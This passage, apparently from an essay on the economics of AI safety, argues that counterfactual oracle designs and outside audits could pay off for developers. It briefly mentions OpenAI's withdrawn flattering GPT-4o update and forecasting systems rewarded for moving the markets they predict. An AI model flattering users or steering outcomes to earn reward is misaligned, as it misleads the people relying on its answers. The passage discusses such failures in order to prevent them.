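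But developers get some of the benefit of safety themselves. OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so a design that prevented such failures would have saved it time and money. Safety could also be a selling point. Wiblin suggests in his summary of the interview that countries such as Canada and the UK could plausibly overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety.

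The particular benefit of a counterfactual design is harder to sell because customers can't see it. An investor who reads a forecast can't tell whether training rewarded the system for moving the market, and so has little reason to pay more for a system that wasn't rewarded for it. An outside auditor could solve this problem for a counterfactual oracle, since its procedure is easier to inspect than a model's goals. The auditor would check that the answers to erase were chosen at random, that they stayed hidden, and that no other answers earned a reward.

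A modest premium might then be enough. In the earlier example of a running service with a million questions, hidden answers and slow learning together removed 3 percent of the answers' total value. If the supplier's revenue fell by the same share, a central bank paying 5 percent more for certified forecasts would more than make up the loss.
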